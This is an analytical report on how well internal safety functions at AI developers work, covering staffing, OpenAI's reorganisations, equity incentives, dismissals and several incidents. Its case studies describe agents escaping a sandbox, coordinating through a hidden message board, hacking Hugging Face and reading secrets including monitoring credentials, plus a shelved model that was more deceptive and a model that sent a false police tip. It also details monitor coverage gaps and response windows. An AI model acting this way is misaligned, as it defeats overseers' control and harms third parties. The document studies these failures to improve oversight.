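| Z.ai, a Chinese developer | 20–30, then "10+" | The company's survey answers, December 2025 and July 2026 |
| Meta | None | Named its teams in the July 2026 survey but gave no number |

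Z.ai's first answer covered three teams, including one that does general model training, while its second covered only its Safety Center, so the lower figure doesn't establish that it cut staff. Even a company's own figure means little unless readers know whom it includes.

The right number of staff also depends on the workload. Suppose Tarn tests each model on 500 exercises, with ten attempts at each, producing 5,000 transcripts. At ten minutes per transcript, reading them all takes about 833 hours, or 21 working weeks. If Tarn launches a model every 40 days, it needs about four people reading transcripts full-time. One person could read a random 5% sample in about a week. A large developer can afford this, so a lack of money wouldn't justify reading no transcripts. People who can design the exercises and work out why a model failed them are harder to find.

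The same safety team becomes less adequate when a company launches models faster. In a July 2026 memo reported by WIRED, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff that the company was training models much faster and that release cycles had become much shorter.

There is one small sign that OpenAI's staff have struggled to keep up. In both of the Future of Life Institute's surveys, OpenAI chose "implementation in progress" to describe its published safety framework, although it had published the second version in April 2025. In July, Anthropic and Meta said they had substantially implemented their frameworks, and Google DeepMind said it had fully implemented its own. OpenAI's answer may differ only because it was the most candid of the four companies.

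### Computing power and money

Testers also need computing power. In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of its computing power to its new Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, criticised the company for investing too little computing power in this problem when he resigned in May 2024, according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024).

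OpenAI's pledge was for long-term research, so even if the company had kept it in full, the staff testing the next release would not have been guaranteed anything. It would be more useful to know how much computing power the testers requested for each model and how much they received. Signatories to the EU code must describe their testers' resources to the AI Office, so officials may know more than the public.

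Safety budgets are just as hard to find. Anthropic's stock-market filing gives the company's total spending on staff, which was $1.711 billion in its latest quarter for about 5,300 people, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*. If the 119 people Glass.ai found cost as much as the average employee, they would cost Anthropic about $38 million a quarter, or 2% of its staff spending. This is a rough estimate because the count is disputed and the calculation leaves out computing power.

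The OpenAI Foundation has promised to spend at least $1 billion within a year, partly on "AI resilience", which includes independent testing and safety research. This charitable spending could be valuable, but it does not pay for more people to check OpenAI's own models before launch.

### How good the testing is

Skill is hard to measure from outside, but the Future of Life Institute's grades for risk assessment offer some evidence. Seven experts judged what each company had done, including how hard its testers tried to draw out dangerous abilities. In July 2026 they gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C+, Meta a D+ and xAI a D−. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral all failed.

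The experts praised Anthropic's tests of whether models scheme or can do AI research unaided, and the broad range of OpenAI's tests. They found "gaping holes" and no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. The grades depend on what companies disclose and also reflect testing by outsiders, so a secretive company with good testers could get a low grade. Still, the grades suggest that the top three companies have people who know how to test a model, and that developers differ greatly.

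Safety researchers also move between companies. Leike left OpenAI for Anthropic, where he leads alignment science, according to Observer. Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. His move kept his expertise in the industry but left OpenAI with one fewer senior person who could challenge its decisions.

### OpenAI's reorganisations

| Date | What OpenAI did | Where the work went |
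|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Dissolved the Superalignment team | To research teams |
| October 2024 | Disbanded the AGI Readiness team | Economists to the chief economist; the rest to various teams |
| February 2026 | Disbanded the Mission Alignment team | Its leader became "chief futurist" |
| July 2026 | Merged its safety and research organisations | To a vice president of research and safety |
| Late July 2026 (disputed) | Reportedly dissolved the Preparedness team | To senior staff responsible for separate subjects |

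OpenAI broke up the Superalignment team after both its leaders, Leike and Ilya Sutskever, had left. The company said it had begun weeks earlier to integrate the team more closely with research. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied that the company was willing to delay releases over safety.

The losses went well beyond the team's leaders, according to Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. Fortune (2024) reported his estimate that the number of people there working on the safety of artificial general intelligence had fallen from about 30 to about 16. He was a critic of the company and was counting from memory, but he had worked with many of these people.

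Miles Brundage's AGI Readiness team ended when he resigned that October. ITPro's *Another senior staffer just left OpenAI* reports that OpenAI moved the team's economists under a new chief economist and split the other staff among existing teams. The Mission Alignment team lasted 16 months. Its leader, Joshua Achiam, resigned in July 2026, a few days before news broke that the head of safety systems was also leaving, according to Gizmodo.

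These teams did different jobs, so counting each disbanded team as a lost check exaggerates how many checks OpenAI has lost. Superalignment was a research group, and Brundage worked mainly on regulation and AI's effects on society. Neither team's main job was to decide whether the next model was safe to release. The July 2026 changes matter more for release decisions because they affected the people who test models.

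Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, had overseen tests for dangerous abilities since 2024. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, which cites Wired, OpenAI appointed Saachi Jain as interim head in his place, reporting to Mia Glaese, the new vice president of research and safety. Glaese had previously led OpenAI's alignment work, so the company did not hand safety to someone interested only in making models more capable. But the head of safety systems would still report to a future vice president, who could have a very different background.

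The fate of the Preparedness team is less certain. It assessed whether OpenAI's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. In December 2025 OpenAI advertised for someone to lead this work from within the safety systems organisation, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). The job included running tests and setting risk thresholds. OpenAI filled the post in early 2026 and still had a head of preparedness when it announced the July merger.

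In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. OpenAI denied this, but the Financial Times did not withdraw its report. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) quotes a spokesperson saying, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team", and adding that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement report to Jain. ETV Bharat received the same statement (*OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team*, 2026).

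Both sides agree that OpenAI has divided responsibility by subject among senior staff, but they disagree partly about whether those people still count as a team. The division can cause problems if nobody considers the risks together. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that strong hacking ability becomes more dangerous in a model that can also work alone for long periods. A cybersecurity specialist and a self-improvement specialist could each find a tolerable result and miss the danger of the combination. Jain could assess the results together if she has the time and staff.

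Several other senior people left that summer, including Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). Bakalar was reportedly OpenAI's only dedicated ethicist. Executives in sales and operations left too. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's head of ethics just quit* cautions that people leave companies for many reasons and that no evidence connects these decisions. Whatever the reasons, the company lost people who remembered why earlier models had needed particular safeguards.

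### Other developers also spread safety around

OpenAI has reorganised unusually often, but by May 2024 Google and Meta had also spread members of their safety and responsibility teams across their companies. In July 2026 Meta told the Future of Life Institute that a single team handled preparedness, red teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and alignment. People on such a team may test models that their own colleagues made safer.

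Anthropic defends a similar approach. It responded to Glass.ai's estimate by saying that safety was "not siloed into one function" but part of the work of all its key teams, though it does have specialised groups for alignment, safeguards and testing for dangerous abilities. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, is apparently also its Responsible Scaling Officer, so one person is responsible for both research and safety, as at OpenAI.

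Anthropic has also lost safety leaders. Mrinank Sharma, who ran its safeguards research team, quit in February 2026. In his farewell note, he described constant "pressures to set aside what matters most". This is evidence of how the job felt to one well-placed person, but he did not identify a decision that went wrong.

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers could not tell which body inside Google DeepMind, if any, could stop a release without the executives' agreement. They recommended an executive risk officer and an independent audit. More testers would not solve the problem, because testers can only report their results to others.

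### Should safety teams be separate?

OpenAI carried out the July merger so that safety staff could influence a model while researchers are still building it. Chen wanted safety to have "an earlier and more direct role in shaping key model, product and launch decisions". A team that first sees a model two weeks before launch can add a filter or ask for a delay, but it can no longer change how researchers trained the model.

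Testers who work close to the research are also better informed. A tester at Tarn who had sat with the training staff would have had more reason to doubt the score of 14.

Critics reply that a safety team inside research is less independent and has less power to delay or block a product, as The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* explains. The person who sets the testers' pay and priorities also wants the model to succeed. That person can weaken the testing without ordering anyone to hide a result, for example by giving the testers nine days for a job that needs twenty, or by moving the most stubborn tester to a different project. Critics of the earlier reorganisations at Google, Meta and OpenAI also argued that a dedicated team more easily gets resources and a place in important meetings.

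Both arguments are plausible, because embedding probably makes testers better at finding faults and separation makes them freer to report them. If embedded testers found 80% of serious faults but reported only half of those, while separate testers found 50% and reported 80% of those, either group alone would report 40% of the serious faults. If a company had both groups and they worked independently, together they would report 64%.

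The real gain would be smaller, since two groups that use the same test software tend to miss the same faults. It would still be useful, and the three lines model allows for this combination. Embedded testers work in or near the first line, helping researchers find and fix problems early. A smaller second-line group, whose pay and budget research managers do not control, reviews the results and challenges the decision to launch. Internal audit then checks both groups.

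OpenAI has part of this structure, because its Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and its Safety and Security Committee can stop a release. But both depend heavily on test results that now pass through the research organisation. Hiring a few reviewers to work for the committee and rerun a sample of tests would fix much of this problem without undoing the merger, and would cost much less than a second full testing team.

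Some evidence suggests that embedded staff can still slow things down. In August, after the merger, OpenAI said it could not rule out that an unreleased model called Astra had reached the company's highest level of concern for hacking ability. According to Tom's Guide, it moved some of the testing into more isolated environments and considered tighter limits on who could use the model. Testers' independence would be harder to maintain if they opposed a launch that research leaders wanted.

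### What responsible-AI staff told interviewers

Before most of these reorganisations, Sanna Ali and colleagues interviewed about two dozen people with similar jobs at technology companies, bringing ethical principles into AI products. Their paper, *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), reports decoupling at these companies too. The staff struggled to get attention in companies organised around product launches, and had trouble showing results in the numerical terms that managers rewarded. Raising a concern was often a personal risk, particularly for people from marginalised groups.

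Frequent reorganisation also hindered ethics staff. They had little formal power, so they relied on knowing whom to ask and who would listen, and each reshuffle broke some of those relationships. If the same is true of safety testers, OpenAI's repeated changes have hindered them too, even where everyone kept their job and the new structure was an improvement.

In *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), Archana Ahlawat, Amy Winecoff and Jonathan Mayer interviewed 26 professionals who worked on AI ethics in industry. These professionals lacked authority over products and had to persuade the teams that made them. They did best when they could present a problem as a legal risk or a product defect, and other concerns were much harder to act on.

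This suggests that persuasion can only partly replace authority. Product managers will want to fix a chatbot that insults customers, but many customers would consider a model that is excellent at hacking a better product, so a tester who wants to hold it back has to argue against its commercial appeal. New laws may give testers better arguments, which would be consistent with the interviews.

Both studies have small samples of people who agreed to talk, and managers might have described the same events differently. The studies also mostly cover ethics staff at technology companies in general. Specialists in dangerous capabilities at leading AI developers may have more status, because their employers publicly treat catastrophic risk as a serious problem.

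### Shares and judgement

Safety staff at AI developers often own part of the company whose products they judge. Stock made up nearly two-thirds of Anthropic's staff costs in its latest quarter. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) puts employees' combined holdings at about $232 billion, an average of roughly $44 million each. The seven co-founders each hold more than $20 billion. If the total includes them, the other employees average at most about $17 million, and many will have far less.

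Legal experts told NPR that concern for the share price could cloud decisions such as whether to delay a risky model. For example, if a reviewer held $10 million in shares and expected a delay to cut the price by 3%, objecting would cost the reviewer $300,000 on paper. If the release carried a 1% chance of an accident that would halve the share price, the reviewer's expected loss from releasing the model would be only $50,000, even though the accident might be a disaster for other people.

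Shares give staff some reason to care about safety, since an accident would lower the shares' value. But the share price reflects harm to the public only to the extent that investors expect the company to pay for it. The bank studies linked well-paid risk officers to better results, but that doesn't justify tying a safety officer's wealth to the next launch.

Wealth can also make people more independent, because someone who owns enough shares to live on can afford to resign. The pressure is greater on people whose shares have not yet vested, or become theirs to keep. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who trained models at Anthropic, gave up his equity to leave and warn the public about the race to build more powerful AI. He had been there four months, and shares begin to vest after six, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us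 all'*.

Coxon was not a safety officer, and he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors. His case shows that some people will speak out even when they stand to lose a lot, but a sensible company would not rely on finding them. It could pay the people who approve releases mostly in cash, or let them keep their unvested shares if they lose their jobs after objecting.

The alternatives to working at an AI developer also pay much less. Hashim's *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* puts the median salary of American professors in philosophy, political science and economics at $80,000 to $124,000, and reports that an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times as much. Hashim worries that experts who might have criticised the companies from outside are joining them instead, and that their incentives then shift in ways they may not notice. A safety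 researcher who falls out with one developer may have to apply to one of its few rivals to keep a similar salary.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three people who worked on safety, which made the risk of losing a job more vivid. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator reviewing that incident. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager on the safety team.

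OpenAI said the three dismissed employees had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information. It denied punishing anyone for raising concerns. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that the company did not link the dismissals to METR or the investigation. Korbak said the company had told him, only verbally, that he was dismissed for how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said OpenAI accused her of reading an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting and had not removed it when she asked.

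The public cannot judge who is right. A company must be able to dismiss people who leak secrets, and safety staff handle some of its most dangerous secrets. But staff who work with outside investigators need to know what they may share. In a joint letter, the three argued that such abrupt dismissals made their former colleagues afraid to speak. The dismissals could have had that effect even if OpenAI had good grounds, because the remaining staff did not know what those grounds were.

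The letter also expressed a fear that OpenAI would use the dismissals to end or restrict its work with METR. OpenAI replied that it agreed with the former employees' recommendations and remained committed to outside evaluators, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). In November it signed the agreement that gives METR and three other evaluators wider access, so this fear has not come true so far.

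Bank supervisors consider meeting a head of audit who has left, and European law forbids organisations to dismiss data protection officers for doing their job. OpenAI could adopt similar protections by requiring its Safety and Security Committee to review the evidence before the company dismisses anyone who is investigating a safety incident, and to speak to that person without managers present. The committee could then uphold a justified dismissal without making any secrets public, and the remaining staff would know that someone outside management had checked it.

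## Have internal functions at AI developers caught problems in time?

The attack on Hugging Face, which two of the dismissed employees had helped to investigate, is the best-documented test so far of a developer's internal checks. Some OpenAI staff saw signs of trouble about six weeks before the company's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and others received an alert two weeks before the break-in. Neither warning stopped the tests that led to the breach. OpenAI did better in September, when a model did badly in alignment tests and the company shelved it before any customer could use it. Anthropic has found and disclosed small lapses in its own procedures, but it took about two months to detect and report a false tip that one of its models had sent to the police.

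### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack, including a research model it never planned to release. The models worked as agents, using software tools to carry out long tasks on their own. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone and offline in a sandbox, a closed virtual computer. Instead the agents left one another notes in a shared store of software packages, using it as a message board. They also got onto the internet, and some broke into Hugging Face while looking for answers to the test.

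On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report that gives dates for what its staff noticed and did. As at the banks, each failure was a failure to notice a problem, report it or act on it.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff noticed | What they did | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Nothing, although agents had begun leaving notes for one another | – | Seeing |
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and saw agents on the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the board | Telling |
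| 27 June | After an alert, responders traced suspicious activity to the hacking test and found the board | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop | Acting |
| 5–6 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of the software store | They rebuilt the store, and the tests resumed on 7 July | Telling |
| 8–13 July | Nothing, while agents got back online and broke into Hugging Face | – | Seeing |
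| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a breach the day before | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was safe | Seeing |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led responders to the agents | They stopped the tests and told Hugging Face | Nothing, but the harm had already happened |

The team that saw the message board in late May had the earliest chance to intervene. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary of the findings, does not name the team or report whom it told. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, concludes that the team decided not to stop the work or pass the information up. OpenAI's wording does not establish this, since the team may have told someone else or thought the notes were a harmless oddity. Mowshowitz's objection that OpenAI published none of its employees' reasoning is stronger. Without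 that reasoning, outsiders cannot tell whether the team misjudged the danger or did not know whom to call.

The missed chance mattered because the research model was still in training in May and June. OpenAI could still have changed the training in late May, but by July it could only try to contain the resulting model. When OpenAI later reviewed a training run that contributed to the model, it found agents searching for hidden files and probing the limits of their tools more and more often. The agents were rewarded for some of this behavior, which trains a model to repeat it.

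On 27 June the monitoring software and the investigation both worked. Responders identified the right test, found the message board and saw that agents were using the software store to move around the network. The on-call staff still advised that nobody needed to stop the test, and OpenAI does not explain why. They may have expected to see hacking during a hacking test. It can be hard to tell whether a model is still taking such a test or has gone outside it.

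Stopping the test would probably have been the better choice even if they thought an escape was unlikely. Suppose that stopping it loses one day of work, and that letting a real escape continue leads to a two-week pause like the one OpenAI imposed in August. Stopping then loses less time on average if the chance of a real escape is more than 1 in 14, or about 7%. The true threshold is lower, because the August pause halted much more than one test and the calculation leaves out the harm to Hugging Face. But engineers have a reason to let a colleague's test run, because they have to explain the lost day if they stop it by mistake and are usually not questioned if they don't stop it.

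The responders did more in early July, when they took the software store offline, removed the shared credentials, closed the flaws they had found and told the store's maker about a flaw within a day. Rebuilding the store also wiped the message board, but only as a side effect. The leaders in charge did not know the board existed, although OpenAI's own responders had found it eight days earlier. One day after the tests resumed, the agents were back online with a new board.

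OpenAI explains that this kind of behaviour does not fit neatly into the usual categories of safety incident and security incident. A security engineer who finds a break-in fixes the vulnerability that let the intruder in. An alignment researcher would also have asked why the models were working together to get round their restrictions, and whether they would do it again if they found another vulnerability. OpenAI needed answers to both questions before it restarted the tests.

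Nobody at OpenAI noticed the breach as it happened. The company already had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, and flag dangerous behaviour. They covered many training runs and most internal coding work, but not these tests. OpenAI later ran its monitors on the records and concluded that its current system would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI had already used what it knew about the incident to improve the monitors.

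An internal auditor could have found this gap in coverage without knowing much about machine learning, by comparing a list of every place where models use tools with a list of what the monitoring covers. Hacking tests that run with the usual safeguards switched off should be near the top of both lists.

A reviewer could also have questioned the test. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and some of the tasks may have no known solution. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. Checking whether a human expert could solve each task might have removed much of what kept the agents searching. The same check would also have exposed the fault at Tarn.

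A moderator outside OpenAI saw related activity before the June alert. Business Today's *Thousands of OpenAI agents made 15,000 edits on German programming wiki* reports that the moderator noticed the first odd posts on 2 June and spent part of every evening for six weeks deleting pages. About half the accounts had names suggesting a link to OpenAI. OpenAI had records that could have explained what the moderator saw as spam on one website.

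On 19 July, a new alert arrived at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. During those five and a half hours, agents used stolen credentials to read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets. According to *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026), the secrets included credentials for OpenAI's own monitoring tool, so a slower response might have put the company's ability to monitor its agents at risk.

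OpenAI has since adopted a rule that might have helped. After the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 19 July that would have meant a pause two hours before the agents read the secrets, provided the responders knew what to pause, but at first they could see only that someone was using credentials strangely. The rule might have made more difference on 27 June, when they knew which test was responsible. If someone had classed that alert as severe enough, staff would have needed proof that it was false to let the test continue.

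OpenAI accepts slightly more blame in its summary than in its technical report. It writes in the report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, but in the summary that they "should have". It also accepts in the summary that weak escalation contributed to the incident. OpenAI now plans to define which behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve its restart. This last step suggests that not everyone knew in June who could make those decisions.

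OpenAI's timeline of the incident does not mention its top safety bodies, the Safety Advisory Group and the Safety and Security Committee. The company describes both as reviewing the investigation and the repairs. The committee's strongest power, to halt a release, would not have helped, because the research model was never going to be released. The committee could have prevented the breach only if someone had told it about an internal test and it had then ordered extra safeguards.

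### Warnings that reached executives

Months before the attack, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to say they feared the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time, according to DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*, a reprint of a New York Times investigation. The employees said OpenAI added no new security measures.

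The two employees had noticed a weakness and told executives with the power to fix it, but the executives failed to act. The employees had already reached the top of the company, unlike a tester who cannot get a colleague's attention and might need a better reporting line. The executives' reply resembles the one TD Bank's auditors got, except that the obstacle was the release date instead of the budget.

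OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri responded that the company takes safety concerns seriously, has internal channels for reporting them and has slowed some development. He also acknowledged "a need to move faster" on security. He did not dispute the emails in his published reply.

The employees spoke anonymously, and the reporters saw the messages but did not publish them in full, so outsiders cannot check exactly what monitoring the employees wanted. If it was the kind OpenAI later switched on, the company's retrospective test suggests that it would have triggered an alert before the breach. The New York Times discloses that it is suing OpenAI over copyright.

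Employees told the reporters that company president Greg Brockman and chief information security officer Dane Stuckey made many of the daily security decisions, and that Sam Altman was not closely involved. The report does not identify who answered the emails. But a president who makes security decisions is also responsible for getting products out, which is the sort of conflict the EU code tries to avoid.

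An email to an executive may also never reach anyone else. If the two employees wrote after California's law took effect in January 2026, and their concerns were serious enough to qualify, the anonymous channel the law requires might have brought them to the board, though possibly not before July.

People outside OpenAI had similar trouble getting a response. Researchers at Hacktron, a security company, found a way into OpenAI's systems in July. DT Next reports that Stuckey at first called it "pretty sad" that they had gone to such lengths, then apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. In September the Objective-See Foundation, a nonprofit that studies security, reported a flaw that could expose a user's private chats. The report sat in the official queue until one of the foundation's researchers contacted Stuckey and friends at the company. They responded quickly, but most people who find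 flaws don't have such contacts.

### The August and September pauses

OpenAI responded much more strongly to the breach than to the warnings. On 18 August, it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) attributes the pause to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that the upcoming Astra model might have reached the highest level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety framework.

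The first reason doesn't show that a check worked in time, because the harm had already happened and Hugging Face had announced it. The second is better evidence. On 7 August, before releasing Astra, OpenAI determined that the model might have reached the critical level, and it extended its monitoring to everything Astra did with tools. Its testing team, however it was structured by then, had seen a danger and told people who acted on it.

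OpenAI did not say who ordered the pause. The Safety Advisory Group can only advise, so the order probably came from Altman or someone he had authorised.

The pause had lasting effects. OpenAI isolated its test environments more strictly, cut back standing access to its systems and required monitoring for all training and tests in which its more capable models use tools. It estimated that the monitoring increased the computing power needed to run the monitored models by 20%. Many of Astra's tasks stayed on hold until engineers had moved them to safer systems, starting with safety work. That order is useful evidence because it delayed work that would have made OpenAI's models more capable.

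OpenAI's new monitors should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a concern, and staff then have up to 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm (Fortune, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026). A dangerous action could therefore continue for about an hour even if everyone followed the procedure. Fortune adds that a model's written reasoning does not always reflect its real motives. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company trains its models in a way that reduces this risk.

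The new safeguards failed within weeks. In September an agent working on a training task reached a public chatbot through a gap in OpenAI's internet restrictions, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Shelves New Model Due to Safety Worries* (2026). A review of past records found other unauthorised internet access that nobody had detected at the time. OpenAI again paused training its most advanced models, from 20 September to 1 October. It did not name who made this decision either.

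This record is mixed. OpenAI again failed to see some of the activity when it happened, but it searched for earlier cases and stopped training over something much less harmful than the July breach. OpenAI reported in its November statement, *Managing frontier AI risk*, that its most advanced training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The faster switch would not have helped on 27 June because nobody gave the order.

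### The model OpenAI did not release

The clearest success came on 28 September, when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model was better than its predecessor at finishing difficult tasks without help, but did worse in alignment tests. PYMNTS, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that it was more deceptive about what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said a model has to stay within its instructions without giving up whenever a task gets hard.

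Here OpenAI's internal testing team saw the problem, its researchers raised it, and the company held the model back before any customer could use it. Tarn's managers found it easier to ignore their problem because the score of 14 looked reassuring, whereas OpenAI's testers had an unfavourable result to show anyone who wanted to launch.

The public still does not know who decided to delay OpenAI's latest model. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reports that researchers raised the concerns and quotes Jain, OpenAI's safety head, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". If Jain could delay it on her own authority, she has more power than OpenAI's published structure suggests. If Altman decided on her advice, the next such decision could depend on how much he wants to release the model.

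OpenAI also had unusual reasons to be careful that week. It had just paused its training for the second time in two months, AI executives were due to meet President Trump at the White House the next day, and Altman had joined other industry leaders in calling for a slowdown. A release that went wrong would have been very embarrassing. The test results were still real, and giving up an October launch was expensive, but these circumstances make the episode weaker evidence of how OpenAI would decide under less public scrutiny.

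OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the delay between the two planned launches was a matter of weeks. This may make it easier for safety staff to ask for a delay next time.

### Companies that missed their own rules

An internal check can also fail because people bypass it. *The Optimist* (Hagey, 2025), a biography of Altman, reports that Microsoft began testing GPT-4 with users in India in late 2022, before its public release and without approval from a safety board that Microsoft ran jointly with OpenAI. Nobody told OpenAI's board of directors, whose independent members found out because an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a board meeting.

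The employee's warning worked, but only by luck. An approval rule needs someone who compares the list of launches with the list of approvals and reports any mismatch to the directors. An auditor could do this in an afternoon without technical skill.

Anthropic made a comparison of this kind in its first year under its scaling policy. In *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), it disclosed that it had finished one set of evaluations three days late and had been unclear about how to record changes to its tests. It also found that testers might have gotten slightly better performance from its models by using standard techniques. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk.

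The three days matter little, but a test that draws out too little of a model's ability can make a dangerous model look safe, as it did at Tarn. It is a good sign that someone at Anthropic looked for such problems and the company published them. The company's remedies were to track compliance better and make the policy more flexible. Flexibility can be sensible when a deadline is arbitrary, but it leaves the next reviewer fewer clear rules to check.

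### Anthropic's unintended actions

In August 2026 Anthropic maintained that its guardrails prevent misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Yet Sabin reports that in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta both disclosed that their models had also hacked real systems during pre-release tests. Google has made a similar disclosure. OpenAI was therefore not the only developer whose staff failed to notice a model leaving its test environment.

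On 9 October 2026 Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most of these cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping, much as OpenAI's agents had. Anthropic called the impact minimal.

In one July case, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a website run by the Philadelphia police. The tip was marked as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable", according to Fortune and The Business Times.

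The right remedy depends on when in those two months Anthropic found the tip. If it found the tip only in September, it failed to see what its model was doing and needs better monitoring. If it found the tip in July but didn't contact the police until September, it failed to tell the people affected and needs a deadline for doing so. At its 2026 pace, Anthropic would launch one or two major models in two months, so a fault in one model's training could reach the next.

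Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations, a strong measure given that it considered the impact minimal. The suspension also makes some tests less realistic, because evaluators cannot observe how a model behaves online.

### How much a few cases can show

These accounts contain roughly seven cases: Microsoft's test in India, Anthropic's late evaluations, the Hugging Face breach, Astra's hacking ability, the September internet access, GPT-6.1, and Claude's actions on real websites. In two of them, Astra's hacking ability and GPT-6.1, staff clearly caught the problem before anyone broke a rule or a model did something it shouldn't have outside the company. Even if the seven were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate would run from about 4% to 71%.

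The sample is also far from random. Banks' successes mostly stay private, but AI developers publicise some of theirs, because shelving a release shows customers and governments that the company is careful. Outsiders don't hear about faults that testers fixed quietly, which makes the observed success rate too low, or about models that left their sandbox undetected, which makes it too high. The size of each effect is unknown.

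The individual cases are better evidence of how checks fail than of how often they fail. OpenAI's account of May and June is fairly credible because a company has little reason to invent a warning that its staff did not act on. Its omissions deserve more suspicion. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked the outside investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July, so OpenAI is the only source for the earlier warnings.

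More evidence may come from the courts and state governments. Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI over the incident, and others have asked it to preserve documents. Internal emails at Wells Fargo revealed what the auditors knew and when, and similar messages at OpenAI could show what the team thought it had seen in late May and why the on-call staff let the test run on 27 June.

A developer could learn more from its own near misses by logging every serious alert, who received it, whether they stopped the work and what caused it. If on-call staff let 50 tests continue after alerts in a year and two of those alerts turned out to be real escapes, the error rate would be 4%, and the board could decide whether that was tolerable. Nobody can tell from the 27 June alert alone whether the staff made a rare mistake or followed a habit that had not gone wrong before.

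## Can outsiders tell whether the internal checks work?

A developer can show its board a log of serious alerts, but the directors have to trust the people who filled it in. Outsiders can test some internal checks, though so far mostly on terms the developer sets. In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let independent evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's evaluators have almost as much access as an employee, while OpenAI's have much less than its chief executive promised.

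### External assessment of internal audit

If an internal audit team reports few problems, the company may be well run or the team may be bad at finding them. The board cannot tell which from the team's own reports. Asking the head of audit won't help much either, because they don't know about the problems the team missed. Managers' opinions may also mislead the board, since managers may be happy with an audit team that leaves them alone.

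The Institute of Internal Auditors requires internal audit teams to have an outside assessment at least every five years. The board should receive the complete results directly from the assessor, so the head of audit can't soften them first. The institute's standards also allow a cheaper version, in which the team assesses itself and an outsider validates the result. But five years is long enough for Anthropic, at its 2026 pace, to launch about 45 major models.

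An outsider can also estimate how many faults a team misses by examining the same material separately. Suppose Tarn's reviewers find 20 faults in a year's model tests. An outside team finds 15, and Tarn's reviewers had already caught six of those, or 40%. If they caught 40% of all faults, there were about 50 in total. The two teams found 29 different faults between them, so about 21 are still undiscovered. The true number is probably higher, because both teams tend to find the obvious faults.

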